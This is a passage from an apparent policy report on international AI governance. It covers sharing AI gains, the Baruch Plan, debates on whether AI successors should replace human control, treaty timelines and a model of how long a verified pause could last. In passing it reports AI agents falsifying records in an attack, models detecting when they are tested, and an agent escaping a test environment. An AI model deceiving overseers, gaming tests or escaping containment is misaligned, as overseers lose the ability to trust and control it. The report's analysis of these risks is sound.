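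Dennis and colleagues also warn that such programmes may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. Open-weight models make this a serious objection. A government that can download a model about three months behind the frontier will not accept a treaty just to use a slightly better model. It might accept a treaty in return for the computing power to run such models for its whole population.

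Money is the most flexible gain to share, since the recipient can spend it on anything. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. They would promise this before anyone had earned such profits, when promising costs them little.

An early promise to share the gains also makes a deal between countries easier. With diminishing returns, if the leader has a 60% chance of winning, 48% of the gains are left to bargain over after each side gets the minimum it would accept. Once the leader's chance reaches 90%, it demands 81% and the rival would accept 1%, so only 18% is left. Bostrom and colleagues compare an early promise to insurance. They also calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone on Earth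 $40,000 a year.

Bostrom proposes sharing the gains through the stock market. Foreign governments and citizens would buy shares in the companies developing AGI, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The shares would give them votes, profits, and a reason not to sabotage the company. He admits that people in poor countries would own very little, but he estimates that the gains would be more evenly spread than if the US government took over AGI development and divided the proceeds equally among Americans, because this division would leave out 95.8% of humanity.

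The main obstacle is that the United States would have to let Chinese investors buy shares in its most sensitive companies. The US government can now block foreign purchases on security grounds, and if a new law kept this power, China would have little confidence in any shares it held.

There is also a moral case for sharing, which does not depend on what the leader gets in return. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even people who did nothing to create it. One of their examples is the modern seat belt. Volvo let other carmakers use the design for free from 1959, and it soon spread around the world. A state that leads in AI, however, may fear that rivals would use the technology against it, a fear Volvo did not have about seat belts.

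The two philosophers distinguish a claim to benefit from a right to help govern the technology. A country could receive generous payments for decades and have no say in what kinds of minds anyone builds. For the long-run future of intelligence, having a say may matter more than receiving the payments.

Shared gains would probably attract most countries easily. A state with no chance of winning the race gives up almost nothing by agreeing to stay out of it, so even a small payment leaves it better off. The United States and China would need the most persuading because they have the most to give up.

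### Power, theft and broken promises

A joint project could put a great deal of power in one place. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains that the leading project would become more powerful if progress were fast, long-lasting and needed little from outsiders. Nobody can yet rule out all three. If developers compete, a government or company that abused its AI would face others with comparable systems, whereas MacAskill's project would aim to have no equals.

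He replies that democratic governments would insist on checks because each would fear the others. That is plausible if several governments can block decisions, but much less so if one government holds most of the votes. The objection is also weaker against sharing gains without joint development, because companies could keep competing while all paying into the same fund.

Adding partners also adds places from which a spy could steal a model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal for a joint project, acknowledges that including more countries may reduce security. If each of ten data centres had an independent 2% chance per year of having the model's parameters stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18%.

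MacAskill would encrypt a model's parameters and split the key among the founders, so that two-thirds of them had to cooperate to unlock the model. This would protect stored copies well. But a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a thief inside the building might still steal it.

The partners might also fear that the host would seize the project once it succeeded. Half the computers in MacAskill's design would be in the United States. To deter a takeover, the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres. He doubts that the US government would accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Bostrom describes a system in which the computers keep running only while enough countries send regular signed messages. A large group of partners could stop the project, but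 no single partner could do so over a minor quarrel.

These devices would not help if the host had copied the model and had enough chips outside the project. So partners would need the inspections that other agreements require, even though they joined to build AI rather than to limit it.

The hardest problem is getting the state that succeeds first to share the gains as it promised. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. In August 1946 a new American law banned that cooperation. Most members of Congress had not known about the wartime agreements. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

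Companies have broken similar promises. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and pledged anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to drop this arrangement, and the company removed the cap later that year.

Even moderate doubt about whether the leader will pay can make its offer not worth accepting. Suppose the rival in the example has diminishing returns, and the leader offers it 40% of the gains. If the rival expects a broken promise to leave it with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 63% likely to pay. The leader could make its offer more credible by handing over something now, such as equity, chips on the rival's territory or money in a fund abroad. These would protect the rival only as long as the leader could not take them back.

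### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of nuclear technology to the United Nations. An international authority would have owned or managed all nuclear activities that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. It would also have inspected every country, licensed safer uses and spread the benefits of nuclear energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as the first formal American proposal of its kind.

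Baruch added two conditions that the Soviet Union disliked. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first. At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

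The order of the steps was an obstacle. Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own work in return for an American promise to disarm later. They also expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority. American leaders feared that they would disarm and then discover a hidden Soviet programme.

A fairer timetable might still have failed to win Soviet agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had supplied much of the American design. He had a good chance of ending the American monopoly and did not want a minority share in an authority that others controlled.

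Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons won ten of twelve votes, but the Soviet Union, the United States' only major rival, was one of the two abstainers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, partly supports this. It helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop the two superpowers from building tens of thousands of them.

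MacAskill avoids Baruch's deadlock by starting without China. A project that included both the United States and China from the start would have to resolve the deadlock, perhaps by dividing the exchange into small matching steps. Each country could move 5% of its AI compute into the project on the same day, let the other inspect it, and move more only if both were satisfied. Even with equal percentages, the United States would contribute about seven times as many chips as China, by Epoch AI's estimates, and would probably demand more votes in return.

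## How could governments discuss the long-run future of intelligence itself?

Governments could jointly limit AI and share its profits without ever agreeing which kinds of minds should exist a century from now. They have no regular forum for discussing that question. Most of the proposals come from philosophers, campaigners and companies, and some people who build AI already take an answer for granted. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI laboratory who did not want AI to rule over people permanently, but saw no other outcome once it became superintelligent. Teslo found that view common in San Francisco.

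### A map of possible futures

Daniel Faggella, the interviewer behind The Trajectory, has urged humanity since 2013 to discuss what it should turn itself into. In *The International Governance of AI*, he proposes a global body with two tasks, steering and transparency. To steer, it would keep a "map" of futures that people want to move toward or avoid, and revise it as technology and opinions change. To ensure transparency, it would set rules for AI and for brain implants that make people more intelligent, and look for stockpiling, aggression and reckless projects.

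Governments would fill in the map by working back from the distant future:

1. Agree on ultimate goals and values.
2. Decide which situations 100 to 200 years ahead would be better or worse.
3. Do the same for 20 to 60 years ahead.
4. Work out which policies and norms they need now to reach the better of those nearer situations.
5. Decide what individuals, nations and organisations should each do to bring them about.

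Suppose governments agreed that nobody should ever need a brain implant to take part in society. In 150 years, people with and without implants would have equal rights. In 30 years, employers would not be allowed to require implants. Today's policy would be to write that rule into labour law before any company sells an implant that makes workers more productive.

Faggella expects hard bargaining over the international body. In *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, written for his research firm, Emerj, he predicts that states with strong AI industries will want permanent seats, fast development and the most advanced research on their own soil. He expects weaker states to oppose permanent seats, ask for slower development and want some of the research moved to their countries.

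He also doubts that his plan can work. He thinks agreement on distant goals is "probably impossible", and that technology may move faster than any bureaucracy. The problem of speed has grown worse since he wrote, when he expected extremely powerful AI between 2040 and 2060. The difficulty of reaching agreement is a reason to change the order of his steps. He observes that the UN's development goals won wide support because they are mostly about relieving suffering, and few people defend suffering. Governments could likewise start with the futures they want to avoid in the next few decades, and leave ultimate values until later.

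### Should people stay in charge?

In March 2026 an American coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), its supporters include former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders and labour organisations. One of the declaration's 33 principles rules out legal personhood for AI. The text on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition page of the campaign group Ekō, calls human control "non-negotiable" but lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". People could therefore let AI make decisions as long as they could take that power back. Like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the declaration would ban superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe.

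In a poll on the principles, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The statement included no tradeoffs, but it would be surprising if a majority wanted the opposite.

The main argument for permanent human control is that people who give power to an AI with bad values may never get it back. If they keep power when AI would have ruled better, they lose some benefits but can still change their minds. Many people would also object to even a wise and kind ruler they could not remove, because they want to govern themselves.

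Faggella disagrees. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences far better than any human's. In a critical essay, *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro interprets him as claiming that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

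Some eminent scientists hold similar views. The astronomer Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors, though the title of his interview in The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes stepping aside conditional on those minds being conscious. Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest award in 2025, compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints the remark). But laws and other adults can restrain a child, and few parents would have one if they thought it might kill everybody.

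Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, replies that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Someone who believes that some experiences are good in themselves, whoever has them, will not accept that. But even Faggella should accept the practical objection that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and that if the successors felt nothing, what he wants to pass on would be lost.

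*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a more cautious case for handing over power, one that doesn't require people to die out. It argues that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle a period of very fast change. It also argues that people have repeatedly made terrible moral mistakes, which would do more harm with more advanced technology. The blogger wants AIs that keep examining their own values, so that they don't preserve the errors of the early 21st century forever.

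Before handing over most important decisions, people would need to see all of the following:

- strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims
- philosophical ability at least equal to that of the best human thinkers
- willingness to change their values for good reasons, and otherwise stable preferences
- far greater intelligence than people have
- a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, and then a period of advising on large ones

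Current systems fail the first test, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records and some models detect when they are being tested. The blogger also compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already delegate most decisions. But voters can dismiss their representatives. If people could also dismiss the AIs, a handover would be compatible with much of the Pro-Human Declaration.

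Governments would also need to discuss how far people may alter themselves, separately from whether AI may replace them. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject AI successors still want posthumans to take over from ordinary people, as long as they become the posthumans themselves. A treaty that kept AI under human control would not prevent this.

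### Keeping the choice open

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord would put off the decision until after a "long reflection". As Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. Plan A's pause would provide some of the time this would take.

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines it as a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. To meet his threshold, a society's prospects must be worth at least half as much as a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify.

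A viatopia would have a very low risk of catastrophe, be able to avoid war, hold debates in which better arguments win over time, and keep many possible futures open. MacAskill compares it to lost travellers climbing a hill to look around before choosing a direction. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, and it might not last many years, because superintelligence could greatly speed up the thinking. MacAskill does not claim to know the destination. When asked about a world shared by people and trillions of AIs, he told 80,000 Hours, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

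Waiting before handing control to AI successors could be better than doing so now. Suppose a future run by AI successors is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and a future run by people is certain to be worth 40. Handing over now is then worth 50 on average. If people wait until they know which kind of successor they would get, they can hand over in the good case and keep control in the bad one, which is worth 70 on average. Waiting is still better if the risk of losing everything in the meantime is below about 29%.

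Waiting is worth this much only to someone who might learn from it. Someone certain that AI should never rule gains nothing by waiting, and someone certain that it should rule loses time. Keeping the choice open also requires somebody to stop impatient companies and governments from acting first. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a world authority strong enough to enforce a long reflection might never allow it to end.

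### OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should increase human power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to set such a limit. Their main worry, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

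They suggest that the permitted gap between AI and people could widen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

To measure capability, they favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning at length. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the gap between AI and people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models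 predicted text better than people did. A limit on how far AI may surpass people would also need tests of planning, persuasion and scientific work.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of the current text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. But after an agent escaped a test environment, OpenAI reports, the company put work on its strongest models on hold in September, including training and tests, which suggests it can stop for a while.

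The essay leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. No company can make that decision for everyone, and society has no procedure for making it.

### Agreements made before the stakes were clear

Governments have twice agreed on rules for distant places before anyone could do much there. In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Argentine troops fired warning shots over a British party in 1952. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions and let the signatories inspect one another's stations.

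The Antarctic Treaty left open who owned the continent. No state had to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's, and none could make a new one. The treaty also did not cover mining. When governments later wrote rules to permit mining under supervision, Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties agreed on a ban instead. From 2048, any of the states that run the treaty can call for a review of the ban.

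The Outer Space Treaty followed in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and bans states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. Governments had already accepted many of its ideas in a non-binding UN declaration in 1963. The treaty does not settle whether a company may own the minerals it digs up in space. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own them, and a few other countries passed similar laws.

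Both treaties were easier to sign because the superpowers gave up little. Neither superpower had a valuable mine in Antarctica or much military need for bombs in orbit. Frontier AI already earns companies billions of dollars, so these treaties are weak precedents for limiting it. They are better precedents for matters in which nobody has invested much yet, such as mining distant asteroids or giving votes to artificial minds.

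### What officials could do by 2036

Scenario exercises would be the cheapest way to start. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 South Africans from rival political camps met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, and wrote four stories about where their country might go. They did not negotiate or have to agree on which party should govern. In one story, meant as a warning, a popular government spent too much and wrecked the economy. Trevor Manuel, who took part, later became a cautious finance minister, though nobody can say how much the exercise influenced him.

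American, Chinese and other officials could do the same with Faggella's map, starting with unofficial talks. The first four futures below come from his list, and the last is an addition. The reactions are inferences from the three positions on who should be in charge.

| Possible future | People stay in charge | Hand over to worthy successors | Keep the choice open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work and people pursue their own projects | Good, if people keep control | Poor, if it lasts forever | Good for now |
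| The world bans brain enhancement and limits AI | Good | Bad | Good only if later generations can lift the ban |
| Some countries enhance their people and others forbid it | Bad, if ordinary people lose power | Mixed | Useful as an experiment, bad if it leads to war |
| Conscious superintelligence spreads through the galaxy | Bad | Good | Too early to choose |
| AI that feels nothing replaces humanity | Bad | Bad | Bad |

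An agreement could begin with the last row. People in all three camps also have reason to reject a future in which one government or company uses AI to rule everyone permanently. Officials could then ask which current policies make those outcomes more likely.

Citizens' assemblies would bring in people who are neither officials nor AI enthusiasts. Members, chosen by lottery, hear from experts, debate and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. A Global Assembly on climate change met online in 2021 with 100 members from around the world, but governments did not have to respond to its conclusions.

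If an assembly on AI had 100 seats divided among countries by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States 4, so American politicians would probably ignore it. Separate national assemblies could instead discuss the same questions with the same briefing material and then compare their answers. Chinese participants might not feel free to criticise their government, but China has some experience with this kind of process. In 2005 officials in the township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank public works projects, then funded the projects the residents ranked highest.

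Governments could build on the Declaration on Future Generations, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The United Nations' *Summit of the Future*, a plan published before the declaration was adopted, also called for an envoy to represent future people and a forum where governments would debate progress. According to Mondial (2024), a magazine on global governance, the envoy's work would include planning for different scenarios. Governments only took note of the envoy proposal, but they agreed to review the declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028.

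A government could use that meeting to propose a regular agenda item on the long-run future of intelligence, after trying out the subject at the Global Dialogue in May 2027. One small state can start such a discussion. In 1967 Malta asked the General Assembly to consider who should benefit from minerals on the deep seabed, which nobody could yet mine profitably. Three years later the Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind, and in 1982 governments included rules for it in the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States did not join the convention, mainly because of those rules.

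Space resources would be a good subject for a provisional agreement. MacAskill's *Better Futures* discusses space governance and AI rights as ways to improve the long-term future. If every automated factory in space could build one copy of itself each year, a single factory would become about a billion after 30 years, so whoever launched the first might control far more than anyone who waited. A UN working group is already drafting principles on space resources, under a work plan that runs to 2027. Governments could allow small mines but forbid machines that copy themselves without limit, and agree that early mining gives nobody permanent ownership. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a larger bargain, in which today's human values govern the nearby part of space and AIs use distant regions to create as much good as possible. Governments don't need to decide on that bargain now, but a rush to claim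 territory would rule it out.

Artificial minds raise a similar problem of numbers. If every digital mind had a vote, a company could outvote a country of 50 million voters by running 50 million and one copies of the same system. Bentham's Bulldog welcomes the prospect that digital minds with rights would eventually make nearly all decisions. Supporters of the Pro-Human Declaration would prevent this by denying AI any personhood. Governments could agree that for ten years they will give no votes to systems that people can copy at will, fund joint research on signs of consciousness, and forbid developers to create systems in order to make them suffer. If some AIs already have interests, this ban would give them some protection while they cannot vote.

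### Would such talks do harm?

Such talks may fail because people's values differ too much, as happened when the UN tried to ban human cloning. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and almost every government agreed with its aim. But the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which several countries wanted to allow, and the treaty failed. In 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration against all human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with Britain and China among those opposed and 37 countries abstaining.

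Governments could have had the narrow ban on reproductive cloning if they had not tied it to the dispute over embryos. With AI, they could likewise reject a permanent dictatorship without deciding whether machines can have souls. They could do so for different reasons, just as countries with very different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, with no votes against and eight abstentions.

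Talk of successors to humanity could also discredit more practical negotiations. The Trump administration already suspects the US-China dialogue of drifting toward global governance, and an agenda item on posthuman minds would be easy to ridicule. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the journalist Jasmine Sun says it is hard to advance safety policy when prominent people cannot even agree that humans should stay in control.

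That is a good reason to keep the subject out of the incident channel and talks on chips. Different officials could discuss it separately, with no power to delay an alert or an inspection. But avoiding it would leave the decision to the developers, some of whom disagree with most of the public. Governments could start from a point of agreement, since Xi and Burnham have both said that people must keep control of AI.

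Early rules may turn out to be wrong. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, before anyone knew whether an AI could have interests. A global treaty would be much harder to repeal than a state law, but governments could still change it. In 1994, they rewrote the parts of the seabed rules that had kept many industrial countries from joining.

Expiry dates would help with some errors, but they would also let one government end a useful ban by refusing to renew it, as with a pause in AI development. Rules that forbid irreversible acts, such as launching self-copying factories, should therefore have no expiry date. Rules that withhold something people could grant later, such as legal rights for AI, should lapse unless governments renew them, so that governments have to look at the evidence again.

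## Which steps have to come first, and how much time is there?

Some irreversible acts are much closer in time than self-copying factories in space. If a developer trains an AI that can do most AI research by itself, or somebody publishes a model that helps people build biological weapons, governments may be unable to enforce limits they had been willing to adopt. The order of the steps and the time each one takes to prepare therefore matter.

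### What governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He describes fifteen, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt to advanced AI development.

| Group | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Smuggled chips spread too widely to count, or many countries start making advanced chips | With difficulty |
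| Limits on training | Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites | Almost impossible for algorithms, difficult for spread-out training |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, publishes one, or lets one copy itself across the internet | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Companies lobby against limits, states refuse inspectors, or society comes to depend on AI | Lobbying and refusals yes, dependence with difficulty |

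A dangerous model is hard to take back because running it takes only a few processors, while training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy would have no reliable way to prove it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of processors.

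By various estimates, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, then after two years at the highest rate it could be trained in less than a year and a half on 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The highest estimate comes from one of Barnett's colleagues, but even the lowest is fast compared with how quickly diplomacy usually moves.

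Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early in five areas:

- **Existing chips:** governments should find them, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing time instead of owning chips.
- **The supply chain:** export controls should keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.
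- **Monitoring:** governments should pay for tools that can tell training from other work and survive an attack by a state.
- **Capabilities:** developers should have to report what their models can do, any incidents, and how many chips they hold.
- **Diplomacy:** the United States and China should tell each other where their large data centres are and how their AI is progressing.

He describes the downsides as relatively small, which is plausible for monitoring research, reporting and diplomacy. The supply-chain measure has larger downsides, because it gives China a reason to build its own chip industry faster and makes China less likely to trust American proposals. Steering small buyers toward rented computing would also make middle powers more dependent on a few foreign companies. But proving that a model is gone is a problem whether or not one wants a halt.

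### How long could a pause last?

An agreement can also become harder to keep after governments sign it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both stop improving AI but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

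In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips, although the gap in ability is the same. The follower needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work within that time.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival never responds. If the rival finds out in time and restarts, both get 1. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

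Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, but has to pay for monitoring. At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of detecting it. By month 18.9, monitoring costs each country the full 1.5, and neither has a reason to keep pausing.

| Assumption | The pause can last until |
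|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and can verify it | Month 25.5 |

If monitoring costs twice as much, deterrence costs 1.72 on the first day, which is more than either country gains from the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause remains worthwhile until month 31.8 of the planned 36. By then, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up.

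If the two countries are equally capable, one that cheats moves ahead immediately, so the outcome depends on how long a lead it needs for a decisive advantage. In the baseline case, an agreement can start only if that lead is at least 6.89 months of full-speed progress. If the lead needed is 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

The real gap may be smaller than the one in the model. If China is three months behind, has a seventh as much compute as the United States, uses the same share of it for research and copies no American methods, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 6.2 months. That is too short for the baseline agreement to start. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement could start and last a little under a year. If China did copy American methods, there would be less time.

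### What the model leaves out

The model's payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the months it gives are not forecasts. It assumes that discoveries are always true and public, but real inspectors raise false alarms and governments dispute their findings. It also treats money as the only cost of monitoring, although governments worry at least as much about spying. Finally, it leaves out renegotiation and repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

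Compute keeps growing whatever the two countries agree. A treaty that also stopped this growth would keep the catch-up time from falling. The results also depend on the assumption about what a cheat gains. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The follower benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

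Deterrence also protects less than it seems to. With a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that 68% to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

Extreme danger can also undermine the agreement. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheats, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

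### How long treaties take

| Treaty | First talks | Signed or adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear test ban | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | May 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12 years 7 months |
| New START, its successor | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year 9 months |

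The dates for the test ban come from the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The chemical weapons dates come from the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* and from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The dates for the nuclear arms treaties come from NTI's *START I* and the US Department of Defense.

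The United States and Russia negotiated New START quickly because they had already spent fifteen years inspecting each other under START I. The final talks on the 1963 test ban were also short, partly because years of earlier discussion had reduced the disagreements, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

States can also start implementing a treaty before it binds them. According to NTI, the parties to START I began exchanging data and carrying out some inspections shortly after they signed it, more than three years before it entered into force.

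The first binding treaty on AI is moving slowly, even though it doesn't limit anyone's AI capabilities. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). To take effect, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one, from the European Union.

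### How fast AI is moving

AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI also helps the people who build it. METR (2026) cites one estimate that AI makes researchers about twice as productive and another that it makes them about four times as productive. Both rest on researchers' own impressions, and METR urges caution about them.

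In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One milestone it tracks is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Gan reports that the project's median forecasts put AI that surpasses human scientists in every field 9 to 18 months after that milestone. The forecasts are very uncertain. Each gives a 10% chance of a much longer gap, more than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the longest.

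Kokotajlo estimates a 50% chance that AI will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave about two years. A treaty negotiated as fast as New START would be in force by then only if formal talks began by about March 2027. Neither the United States nor China has proposed talks on limits on AI.

Other forecasts leave much more time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the same survey had put the date at 2060. If 2047 is right, even a treaty as slow as the one on chemical weapons could be ready in time. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that governments have to act between the first credible evidence of a dangerous ability and its use. It conjectures that this period will be shorter than the time past treaties took, and notes that states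 limited the weapons it compares with AI only after using them.

Recent experience with hacking supports the conjecture. Models that anyone can download match the hacking ability of the best closed ones after about four to seven months. Among the treaties discussed here, only the nuclear accident convention took effect that quickly, six months after Chernobyl.

### An order for the steps

Several steps are useful even if governments never limit AI. A staffed incident channel can stop a runaway AI agent from causing a diplomatic crisis, and reports from developers help a government protect its own networks. Governments can also run joint safety tests and discuss the long-run future of intelligence without committing to a treaty.

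Limits need more preparation. The parties must know how many chips exist, have monitoring tools that withstood hostile tests, and agree on what counts as a violation. Each government also needs the legal power to make its companies comply and a plan for responding if the other side cheats. Governments can make all of these preparations before they are willing to adopt limits.

Joint development, a ceiling on training and restrictions on research all need a change of political will. More technical work can make these steps cheaper and safer, but it cannot produce that change.

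The dates and sponsors below are judgements.

| Years | Step | What must exist first | Likely sponsor | New political will needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Staff the incident channel and hold drills | Fast reporting from companies to their own governments | United States and China | Little |
| 2027–2028 | One international form for incident reports | A short list of incidents to report | Britain, through the G20 | Little |
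| 2027–2028 | Regular reports from developers on capabilities and chips | National or state laws | Each government, perhaps after California or the EU | Some |
| 2027–2028 | A register of new AI chips | Chipmakers' sales records | United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China | Some |
| 2027–2028 | A month-long trial of monitoring tools | A host that accepts foreign sensors | Singapore or Norway | Little |
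| 2029–2031 | Exchange data-centre locations, then visit commercial sites | The register, and rules to protect company secrets | United States and China | Some |
| 2029–2031 | A ceiling on training, with a review every six months | Tested monitoring, power over companies, and a plan for violations | United States and China, then chip-supplying states | Much |
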